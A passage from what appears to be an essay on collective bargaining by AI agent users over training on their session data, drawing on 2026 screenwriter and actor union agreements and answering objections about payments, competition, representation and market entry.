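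Training was harder to negotiate. The 2026 agreement (WGA, 2026) adds a duty for studios to tell the guild in writing when they license scripts to train a generative AI system and, if the guild asks, to meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The duty applies only if the studio is paid, the buyer is an unaffiliated company and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains its own private model on the same scripts doesn't have to give this notice, though it must still meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of AI. Members approved the agreement by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA reported in April.

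Actors obtained the same notice in their 2026 agreement, but much stronger rules on digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a particular performer. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios must now pay at least the daily minimum rate for a replica they didn't create themselves. From July 2027, they will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. They must also limit who can access replicas, and they remain responsible for compliance after transferring a replica unless the union approves the new owner.

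The actors could win the right to consent to replicas and be paid for them because it is obvious whose face is on the screen. A model trained on thousands of performances doesn't visibly use any one of them, and for training even a strong union won only notice and a discussion. Agent users are in a similar position to actors in the training case, because their sessions affect a model without appearing in it.

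One of the actors' rules would still be worth copying. During a strike, studios may not use a performer's replica for work that needs consent and that the performer could refuse to do. The equivalent for agent users would be a promise that the provider won't simulate them to replace the sessions they withhold.

The actors also failed to get a payment they wanted. Before the talks, many expected their union to ask studios to pay into a fund whenever they used a wholly synthetic actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider this, and that the union accepted notice, bargaining and arbitration instead. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* adds that the union can't strike over the issue until 2030, and that some members expect the limits to do little.

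Both unions have a legal status that users couldn't create just by signing up members, and no law requires an AI provider to answer a letter from its users' representative. Once a majority of a group of employees chooses a union, American labour law makes it the representative of the whole group and obliges the employer to bargain with it in good faith. Individual workers can't undercut the union by making cheaper deals of their own on the matters it negotiates.

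### Objections and replies

*The payments would be tiny.* In the worked example, a group of 30 million people would get about 58 cents each a year, which would hardly cover the cost of paying them. Freedman's preference for control rather than wages is a good reply, because a term that protects every member at once can be cheap to provide. No individual would pay for an independent audit of whether the provider respects opt-outs. But if the audit cost $500,000 a year, that would be less than 2 cents per member of the group, and far below the $35 million that the provider would lose if they all refused.

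Similar terms include notice before the provider changes a default, a ban on training on the contents of private files, and deletion within 30 days. They also carry less legal risk than a demand for money, but they help only if they can be enforced. The screenwriters can take a dispute about notice to arbitration, whereas a provider can drop a voluntary promise to its users in the next version of its terms of service.

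*Users gain from better models.* A successful data strike would make the product worse for everyone, including the strikers, who also rely on data from other people's sessions. Wührl and colleagues describe a similar conflict among writers and artists, who may want payment for their own work while using other people's for free. The objection is strong against a permanent refusal but weaker against bargaining, which aims for an agreement that lets training continue. Vincent and colleagues go further and argue that people supply better data when they share in the gains. That is plausible for commissioned work, but they offer no measurements, and a developer's corrections to an agent are probably just as good whatever the terms.

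Competition between providers may make collective negotiation unnecessary, but it seems to protect only customers who compare data terms before buying. Providers compete on these terms for businesses, and would do so for consumers if many of them cared. A user who dislikes Google's terms for Gemini Spark can choose another agent, but recent changes to consumer terms, at Anthropic in 2025 and at GitHub in 2026, made them less protective of users' data. A representative could compare terms for consumers, which would require no negotiation and involve very little legal risk.

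*The representative may not speak for its members.* Union members can vote on a contract and vote out their leaders, and American unions must by law fairly represent everyone they bargain for. Someone who claims to speak for a million agent users may have only a mailing list. Even an accountable representative has to choose whose interests come first. Most users might accept stricter rules on specialist sessions in exchange for a small discount, and the specialists would lose the most. Separate assemblies for such groups, together with RadicalxChange's right to leave, would reduce the problem, but both would also make the representative smaller and easier for a provider to ignore.

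If every developer of AI models had to license session records, the largest providers could most easily afford it, and they would need fewer licences because they have their own users. A start-up might be unable to enter the market. An incumbent could also pay for exclusive rights just to keep the records from its rivals. Vincent and colleagues suggest licences that are open to everyone except the market leaders, which would have to negotiate. A representative could also refuse to grant exclusive rights. These rules would protect small companies but reduce members' income, because providers pay more for exclusive records.
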